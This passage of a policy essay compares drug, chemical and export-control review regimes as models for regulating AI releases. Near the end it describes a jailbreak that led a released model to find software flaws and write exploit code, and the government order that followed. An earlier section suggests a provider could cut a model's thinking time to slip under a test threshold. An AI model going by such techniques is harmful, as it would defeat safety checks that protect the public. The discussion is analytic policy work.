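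The corrected percentages correspond to serious problems in about 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 11 of the others. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the others, about four would have had serious problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. But with so few cases, a handful of disputed warnings can noticeably change the result, which is why the argument over records mattered.

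Carpenter and three other political scientists returned to the question in 2011 with more drugs and more controls. They first showed that deadlines affect the timing of officials' decisions. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

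Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each one treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved near their review deadlines, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. They suggest the reason may lie in the last stage of a review, when officials consult outside experts and settle the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they lacked time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels.

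FDA staff later got a different result in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017), which examined 219 drugs in an internal FDA database. By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The researchers found no link between the timing of a review and these events, and concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen them from the data they had. They were assessing their own agency, and two of them had signed the 2008 letter, but they followed the drugs for longer than the early study could.

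Outside researchers found a link again in the same year. Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years, according to their abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The count included less serious events than the FDA staff's did, such as safety announcements. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events than the rest, so speed alone doesn't explain the pattern.

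Differences in how difficult drugs are to review may explain part of the higher rate of problems among drugs approved near the deadline. Officials can approve a clearly safe drug early and spend the whole review period on a doubtful one, which would have more problems even without a rush. The 2011 study adjusted for several signs of difficulty, but no database records how doubtful a drug looked to its reviewers. The evidence that approvals cluster before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that rushing harms patients, although that harm remains plausible.

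Officials also seem to hurry when no formal deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) that about 15 per cent of American drug approvals came in December, nearly twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these periods had more reports of hospitalisations and deaths. The economists could not measure how much the drugs helped patients, so they could not say whether slower reviews would have done more good than harm.

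They suggest that regulators re-examine some drugs from busy periods before giving final approval. An AI authority could similarly let its officials extend a limited number of reviews, so that they would not have to choose between a hasty clearance and an unnecessary objection. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines.

### Reviews in one or two months

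In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched a much faster programme. Companies whose drugs served any of five national priorities could receive a voucher for a review lasting one to two months. Voucher holders could also submit parts of the application as they finished them and have closer contact with reviewers. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

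McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. The health department says the pilot is continuing, but Liu (2026) writes in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that it was quietly shelved. Barrie (2026) notes in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts had repeatedly questioned how the agency chose the recipients.

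It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed safety problems. Among the drugs in Downing and colleagues' study that had a safety event, the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. An older programme, the breakthrough therapy designation, gives promising drugs more help from senior FDA staff during their trials. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarises a study that found the designation shortened development without a detectable loss of safety. Early advice to companies may therefore be a safer way to save time than a shorter final review.

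### Conditions after approval

The FDA can approve a drug with conditions, which the company often negotiates with officials before the decision. Some conditions require new studies, and others restrict who may prescribe the drug or how patients receive it. For instance, a company may have to enrol every patient in a central registry. Such conditions keep a risky but useful drug available, but they add paperwork for doctors and patients.

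Officials can remove a condition when new evidence shows it is unnecessary. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects on two quit-smoking drugs, Chantix and Zyban, and required a large trial. The trial found similar rates of serious psychiatric events among people taking either drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo, including those who already had a psychiatric illness (Racoosin 2025). In 2016 the agency removed the boxed warning and the risk-management programme, but kept a leaflet for patients. Officials could likewise pair a condition on an AI model with a study to test whether the condition is still needed.

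Of 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 37 carried no requirement or promise to run new clinical studies after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

Under accelerated approval, by contrast, the FDA approves a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then run further studies to confirm that patients actually do better. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found a median of 164 patients in the trials that supported these approvals and 520 in the confirmatory trials that followed.

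*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of the 52, 33 later won full approval, companies withdrew 11 from their original use, and eight still had provisional approval. The FDA added safety warnings or took other safety action on 36 of the drugs, with the first action coming a median of 2.2 years after approval. Patients got some effective drugs years earlier than they otherwise would have, but some took drugs whose benefit nobody confirmed.

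A product can also be withdrawn before its confirmatory study is finished. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and allowed its maker, Biogen, nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024 and ended the trial early. That is unusual for a medicine, but an AI provider that replaces its model every few months could retire each version before a long study of it was complete.

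## New chemicals: what happens when the review clock runs out

In 2016 the United States kept its deadline for reviewing new industrial chemicals but reversed the default outcome when that deadline passes. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Until June 2016, the company could start production if the EPA had not acted within the 90 days. Since then, it has had to wait until the agency makes a finding about the chemical's safety. Few laws allow such a direct comparison of the two defaults, although Congress changed other parts of the Act at the same time.

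### The notice and the clock

A company must file a "premanufacture notice" with the EPA before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory of chemicals in commerce. A slightly altered molecule is a different chemical and needs its own notice, much as if every retrained AI model counted as a new model.

The notice describes the chemical, its planned uses and volumes, the workers who will handle it and how the company will dispose of it. The company must hand over any safety data it has, but normally doesn't have to run new tests before filing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the filing fee was $16,000 under a 2018 rule and rose to $37,000 in 2024, with a discount of about 80 per cent for small businesses.

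The EPA has 90 days to finish its review. The U.S. Code lets it extend the review to as many as 180 days for good cause if it publishes its reasons. The company can also agree to pause the review period, for example while it runs a test or negotiates conditions. The company has a strong reason to agree, because the EPA might otherwise restrict the chemical based on limited information.

Under a December 2024 rule, companies must now submit detailed information at the outset. If they send it later, the EPA may restart the clock, according to *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A company that sends a missing study on day 80 could therefore wait 170 days without any formal extension.

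### Before and after 2016

Before 2016 the EPA screened the notices and concentrated on the chemicals that seemed most likely to be dangerous. It could propose an order to restrict one of them, but if the maker objected within 30 days, the order did not take effect and the agency had to ask a court for an injunction, much as the FTC does to block a merger. The EPA's orders now take effect without a court, as the FDA's clinical holds do.

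Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that between 1976 and 2016, 80 per cent of new chemicals went on the market without a formal safety review. The transcript is in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026). In some cases the EPA was reasonably confident that the chemical was safe, and in others the 90-day review period ran out before it could act. Freedhoff did not say how many there were of each, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't show how often slow reviews let a dangerous chemical through.

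Since 2016 the EPA has had to make one of five findings about every new chemical, without considering costs:

| The EPA's finding | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Make it only within limits the EPA sets, or not at all |
| The EPA has too little information to judge | Make it only as an EPA order allows |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Make it only as an EPA order allows |
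| Production will be large, with substantial release or human exposure | Make it only as an EPA order allows |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Start at once, even if the 90 days are not over |

A lack of evidence about a chemical now counts against the company, whereas before the amendment it usually helped the company because the agency had little to present in court.

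The EPA must issue an order at least 45 days before the review period ends. In a 90-day review, officials therefore have only 45 days to decide that a chemical needs restrictions and to write them, which gives both sides another reason to pause the review.

If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the filing fee unless the company caused the delay. The company still cannot start production. The refund is a weak incentive to meet the deadline, and it takes money from an office already behind. The FDA had far more fee money at stake in its drug-review targets.

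### The backlog

The EPA had 571 submissions pending on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, an association of chemical makers, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May, of which 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year (*The TSCA Backlog*, 2026). Elsewhere the same page gives 409 out of 446, almost the same share. The association's total is probably lower than the law firm's because it leaves out most exemption applications.

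A case past 90 days may still be lawful, because the EPA may have extended the review or the company may have agreed to a pause. Extensions end at day 180, so they cannot explain the 307 oldest cases, though long pauses might explain some. In *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also remarked on the delays, writing that the 90-day review "often takes years in practice".

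Freedhoff and many Democrats blame a staff shortage. In March 2026 Freedhoff said that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year, along with a third of the lawyers who supported its work on chemical safety. The part of the agency that runs the programme had lost about 40 of roughly 360 people. These departures must have made reviews harder, but the backlog existed before them and shrank slightly in the first five months of 2026.

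Money has also been short, though less so recently. Congress meant fees to cover a quarter of the programme's costs, which the EPA put at $146.8 million a year in 2024. From 2019 to 2024 the agency collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in fees in every year but one. Its general funding for chemical reviews rose from an average of $59.7 million a year in 2016–2022 to $96.4 million in 2025, yet the delays continued. The Congressional Research Service cautions that more money may not speed up complex reviews. The EPA's authority to charge fees runs only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

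Another explanation for the delays is that companies send incomplete notices, a problem the EPA hoped to address with its 2024 rule. Richard Engler, a former EPA official who testified for a coalition of chemical companies, accepted that poor submissions cause some delays but denied that missing data are the main cause. He also blamed the agency's errors and its broad reading of what "may present" a risk. Engler's clients and EPA officials each have an interest in blaming the other side.

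The duty to review every chemical best fits the timing of the backlog. Congress greatly increased the work each notice requires but left the deadline at 90 days. According to the American Chemistry Council, companies filed far fewer notices after 2016, and the number has never recovered. If the queue grew while fewer notices came in, each review must have taken more work, or the agency must have had less capacity to do it. Too few staff and poor filings probably made the problem worse.

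Under Biden, the EPA had some success in speeding up reviews of chemicals for making computer chips. It put them at the front of the queue and developed a standard way to assess them. Freedhoff said these reviews took about a third as long as others. Part of that gain presumably came from making other chemicals wait longer, but the standard method also saved work because officials did not have to study the same hazards each time. An AI authority could develop standard assessments for common kinds of update.

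### Orders for one company, rules for all

The EPA now restricts most of the new chemicals it reviews, and Engler put the share at 85 to 90 per cent. In the first half of 2026, the agency made only 13 findings of "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms.

The restrictions usually come in a consent order, which the company negotiates with the EPA and signs. If a new lubricant additive harms fish and irritates the lungs, for example, the order might forbid the company to release it into rivers or sell it as a spray, and require another toxicity test once production reaches a certain volume.

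A consent order binds only the company that signed it. Once that company starts production, the additive goes on the inventory, and a competitor could make the same chemical without a notice and sell it as a spray. To prevent this, the EPA writes a "significant new use rule", which lists the uses that would require any company to file a new notice and wait for a review. In the example, the rule would list spraying and release into rivers.

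Under the U.S. Code, the EPA must weigh four factors when it decides what counts as a significant new use of a chemical: the expected volume, any change in the type of exposure, any increase in the amount or duration of exposure, and how companies will make, distribute and dispose of the chemical. Within 90 days of restricting a chemical, the agency must consider issuing a significant new use rule, and it must publicly explain any decision not to. In the first six months of 2026, it published 64 final rules and proposed 56.

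This is a promising model for AI because the reviewer can write a separate trigger for each product. After reviewing a chatbot, officials might list the changes that matter most for it, such as letting it run commands on a computer or offering it to children. The provider could make other changes without filing. But such a list works only for changes that officials foresee. The additive also remains the same substance whoever makes it, whereas an AI model's next round of training may give it abilities that make the list out of date.

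A Senate bill, still a discussion draft in 2026, would go further by limiting approval of some chemicals to the uses described in the notice. Each of these chemicals would stay off the inventory, and an enforceable plan would bind every company in its supply chain. Freedhoff liked the idea but expected setting it up to take staff away from pending reviews.

The draft would also exempt some new chemicals that are "equivalent" to ones already on the inventory. Freedhoff objected that the EPA had never reviewed most of the chemicals on that list. Senator Jeff Merkley gave the example of oils made from melted plastic, which companies compare to naphtha, a petroleum product. The oils can contain many additives that naphtha does not, and Freedhoff doubted that the EPA had ever reviewed naphtha under the Act either. An AI provider could make a similar argument by showing that an update behaves much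 like the previous version, but this would be good evidence of safety only if someone had properly examined that version.

### Small volumes and Europe's tonnage bands

Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption instead of filing a full notice. The EPA aims to decide within 30 days, though it often takes longer. The American Chemistry Council says these and related exemptions make up more than half of annual filings. Until the 2024 rule, a company could start making the chemical if it heard nothing within 30 days, but it now needs the agency's approval.

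A chemical made in small volumes can still be dangerous if it persists in the environment or is harmful in tiny amounts. Merkley said the EPA had allowed 600 PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, under low-volume exemptions. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* notes that the 2024 rule made new PFAS ineligible for these exemptions. Officials decide case by case for other toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. Environmental groups wanted to make all of those ineligible too, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026. The EPA expects to refuse most exemption requests for them, but might grant one for a chemical that stays inside sealed chip-making equipment.

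The European Union's main chemicals law, known as REACH, relies much more on volume. A company must register a chemical once it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year, and must supply more data as the amount grows:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what the company must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day toxicity study and a written safety assessment |
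| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day toxicity study and tests of effects on unborn animals |
| Over 1,000 | Also further long-term and reproductive studies |

Before running the longer animal studies, the company submits a testing plan to the European Chemicals Agency. It may start production three weeks after registering unless the agency objects. In that time the agency checks only that the file is complete, and it examines the quality of some files later. The company can therefore proceed if it hears nothing, as in the United States before 2016, but in Europe it has to produce basic safety data first. This approach moves work from officials to companies and relies on companies to report their results honestly.

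A company that moves into a higher band must submit more data even if the chemical has not changed. An AI law could similarly require more testing as a system gains users, even if the provider has not updated it. But quantity and user numbers are crude measures, as deal value is for mergers. Ten companies could each import 900 kilograms of a potent poison a year without registering it, and an AI system with few users could still help one of those users do great harm.

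### What each default costs

If a company can go ahead when the regulator misses its deadline, a late review puts workers who handle the chemical, people who live near the factory and consumers at risk. They may not fall ill for decades, and often can't prove the cause. If the company has to wait for approval instead, the delay hurts the company and its customers, who know exactly what they are waiting for. Politicians therefore hear much more about these delays, even if allowing chemicals through before the review is finished does more harm.

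Delay can also harm health and the environment, because customers keep using older chemicals. Senator John Curtis described aircraft that use a worse chemical in the cargo hold, although the EPA has approved a safer one for the passenger cabin. Engler said many of his coalition's members had abandoned the American market. These accounts come from companies and their allies, and nobody at the hearing estimated the total loss.

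Suppose an authority receives 100 notices a year, five of them for dangerous products, and finishes 40 reviews on time. If it picks those 40 at random, the late 60 will include about three dangerous products and 57 harmless ones. Approving the late 60 by default would release the three dangerous products, while refusing them would delay the 57 harmless ones. Refusal is then the better default only if releasing one dangerous product does more harm than delaying 19 harmless ones. If officials can identify the riskiest notices and review them first, as the EPA tried to do before 2016, fewer than three dangerous products will be among the late reviews, which strengthens the case for approval by default.

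Automatic approval after a deadline pushes officials to finish on time, but it also gives companies a reason to stall. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised this danger with the draft bill, which would automatically approve some chemicals when the review period ended. A company could ignore the EPA's questions until then. A law could prevent this by pausing the review period until the company answers. The same safeguard would suit AI proposals that allow a model to be released if the evaluator is late.

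Under the 2016 amendment, the EPA can also issue an order that lets a company start production while it gathers the missing data. An AI authority with this power could let a provider release an update to a limited number of customers, with its riskiest tool switched off, while testing continued. The public would be less exposed than under approval by silence, and the provider would not have to wait for the whole review. But officials would still have to write the order on time, and someone would have to check that the provider obeyed it.

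## Export controls: technical thresholds, licences and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The department used export control law, which usually serves to keep goods and technology with military uses away from hostile governments. Anthropic learned of the licence requirement only after release, whereas a chemical company knows before it starts production that a new chemical needs a notice.

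Most export controls work differently from that order. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the rules in advance, and a company that needs a licence applies for it and waits.

### What makes an export need a licence

The bureau's control list describes items by technical measurements, such as the speed of a chip or the accuracy of a machine tool. Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. For instance, an American company may need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in Singapore if the owner's parent company is Chinese. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to such buyers at any destination outside the United States.

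A buyer's plans can also mean that an item needs a licence when it otherwise wouldn't. For example, an exporter needs a licence for ordinary software if it knows that Chinese military intelligence will use the software.

Export controls cover information as well as goods. If an American firm shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export".

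Licence triggers based on who uses a model and for what purpose would catch some changes that a technical threshold misses. For example, a provider that opened a restricted model to the public would need a licence even if the model had not changed. But these triggers would be harder to apply to AI services than to chips, because a chip exporter signs contracts with buyers it can investigate, while an AI provider may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card.

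### The licence clock

The Bureau of Industry and Security must decide on a licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registering it, under its *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 report from a Washington research institute, sets out the stages. The bureau has nine days for a first review. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one.

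If the bureau registers an application on 2 March, it must refer the case by 11 March, and the other departments must reply by 10 April. If they disagree, the committees have until 31 May to settle the matter. Time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question does not count, so an applicant that takes three weeks to reply moves the final deadline to 21 June.

If another department does not respond within its 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection. If the bureau's own decision is late, the exporter must still wait for the licence before shipping, just as an American company with a new chemical has had to wait for a decision since 2016.

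A licence normally lasts four years and covers the items, quantity, buyer and use that the company described. Officials often add conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to allow inspections at the buyer's site. The regulations list changes that need no new approval, such as a lower price. Without a similar list for minor updates, a licence for an AI model would be out of date within weeks.

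In fiscal year 2023 the bureau took an average of 38 days per application and denied 2 per cent of 37,943 applications, or about 760, according to Marine Link. Nearly all the waiting therefore fell on exports that officials did not refuse. Companies seldom apply for exports they expect the bureau to reject, so the denial rate doesn't capture all the exports that licensing prevents.

Reviews have since slowed. They averaged 62 days in 2025, according to a letter to the bureau that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July. In the CSIS survey, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 31 per cent of companies had waited one to two years for a licence.

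The official average and the surveys can both be right. The CSIS survey had only 31 respondents, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and recruited them through trade associations that want faster licensing. The official average would also understate how long exporters wait if it counted only finished cases.

In its letter, the committee blames major delays on the loss of about 20 per cent of the Commerce Department's staff. But several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while officials waited for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. More staff would not help with those cases. Some companies hired law firms with personal connections at the bureau just to find out where their applications stood, which few small companies could afford to do.

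### Chips built to fit the limit

In October 2022 the bureau began to require a licence to export to China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it handles.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

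312 × 16 = 4,992

It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, the A800 did not need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the data-exchange limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a limit on processing power per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from combining many small chips that each stayed below 4,800. For some chips in a middle range, exporters could file a notice 25 days ahead instead of applying for a licence.

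Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one part of the middle range began. It also stayed below the limits on power per square millimetre. The H20 was much slower than the A100 at calculation but had very fast memory, which matters a lot when a trained model answers questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, along with any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed.

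Companies can tell from a published limit whether they must apply for a licence, but their engineers can also design products to stay just under it, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip. The US limits still had some effect, because the A800 was worse than the A100 for jobs that spread a model across many chips. An AI provider could adjust much faster than a chipmaker. If a law set a limit on a model's score in a hacking test, the provider could shorten the model's thinking time until the score fell just below the limit, then lengthen the thinking time again after release.

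The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) takes account of memory speed but is more permissive. Officials now consider applications for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The MI325X scores about 20,900 by AMD's published speeds, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products. The exporter must also show, among other things, that American customers will not face a shortage and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

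### A letter to one company

The government stopped H20 exports with an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and officials do not have to publish it or ask for comments first, as they normally would for a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Nvidia received one about the A100 in August 2022, about six weeks before the first public limits.

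Such a letter is useful when a danger is urgent and officials have not yet worked out a general rule. Officials may also prefer a letter because they want to avoid announcing the exact weakness that worries them. But competitors can keep selling similar products, and other companies cannot tell from the letter what would make the same requirement apply to them.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

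Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers passed requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. A trigger based on training compute could not have distinguished the two models, although Mythos 5 was far more useful to a hacker.

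At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and had no end date.

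Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the restriction applied only to foreigners. Applying for a licence for each foreign user would have been unworkable, because the company had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and the bureau had handled fewer than 38,000 applications in a year.

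Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no technical details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail to block them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

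The jailbreak came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as enabling a cyber weapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claim that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

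Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

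The remaining, more worrying possibility is that a better jailbreak existed. Anthropic stressed in its statement that no tester had found one that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. But it had acknowledged in its launch announcement that the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Officials could reasonably have treated a narrow jailbreak as a warning sign that called for more testing, but it would not have been clear grounds for a worldwide shutdown.

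The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. No formal review is on record, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared the model, objected to it or did both at different times.

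### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June a second letter let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

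The model with fewer safeguards came back first. Anthropic and the government could identify the organisations that would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. As in an early drug trial, a few known users got access before the general public. But for two weeks the order had also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein had warned that controlling the models could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

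The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

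Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It would tell the government about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response. It also offered computing power for joint research and promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

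The company had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

The repair therefore changed the software around the model, and a later update to that software could weaken the repair. The published commitments set no threshold for changes that Anthropic must take back to the department. If the company loosened the classifier to reduce false alarms, as it said it hoped to do, it would have to decide for itself whether to tell officials first. A licence could have settled this with a test, such as whether the classifier still blocks at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks.

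### A stop without a deadline

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences, but they did not formally review this order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require the three departments' approval, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the Commerce Department had evaluated the risks itself and that assessing models was CAISI's job. The quickest form of export control therefore had the fewest checks, although this order affected far more people than a typical licence does.

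If Fable 5 had really given hackers a powerful new capability, they could have kept using it during a month of consultation, and a public explanation might have taught others the technique. Neither risk justifies denying the company a detailed explanation or a deadline for officials to review the order. Anthropic, which was worth more than $900 billion and had daily access to officials, got its models back in 18 days. A small developer might have had to wait much longer.

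The FDA's clinical hold would be a better template. It also takes effect immediately, but officials must explain it and answer the company's response by set deadlines. An AI authority with an equivalent of the FDA's partial hold could have switched off Fable 5's ability to work on software security and left the rest of the model available.

The order also had no published trigger. The government acted on new information about an existing weakness in the model, which had not changed between 9 and 12 June. A law that required filings only for updates would not have required one here. A law could instead set how serious a jailbreak must be before officials may stop a model, and require providers to report serious jailbreaks.

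Anthropic has proposed a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. An authority using such a scale would need its own testers, since a developer has a strong incentive to score its own model's weaknesses low.

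Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. The export regulations allow companies to appeal some of the bureau's actions, but the appeal goes to the head of the bureau and doesn't normally suspend the action. Congress has also exempted export controls from the general law for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company that sues must usually argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

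### Is using a model an export?

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, made the first of those arguments. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes the company's argument that no entry on the control list covers access to a model that runs on the provider's own computers.

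Fable 5's users send it text and receive text back, but never obtain its weights or code. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. The military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited also names particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

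The government had some plausible replies. Lutnick also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had apparently never used. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover a model's answers if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests another argument, based on distillation. A foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers and gain some of Fable 5's abilities without receiving the weights.

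Both arguments fit the order badly. If only dangerous answers count as exports, the department could have required a licence for those and left people free to use Fable 5 for translation or accounting. Distillation is a real risk, but a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from ordinary compiled software, and the regulations still do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The government's case would have been strongest for the weights, but an order limited to them would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and none of its ordinary users.

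Legion dropped its case once access returned, so no court decided the question, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same approach again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

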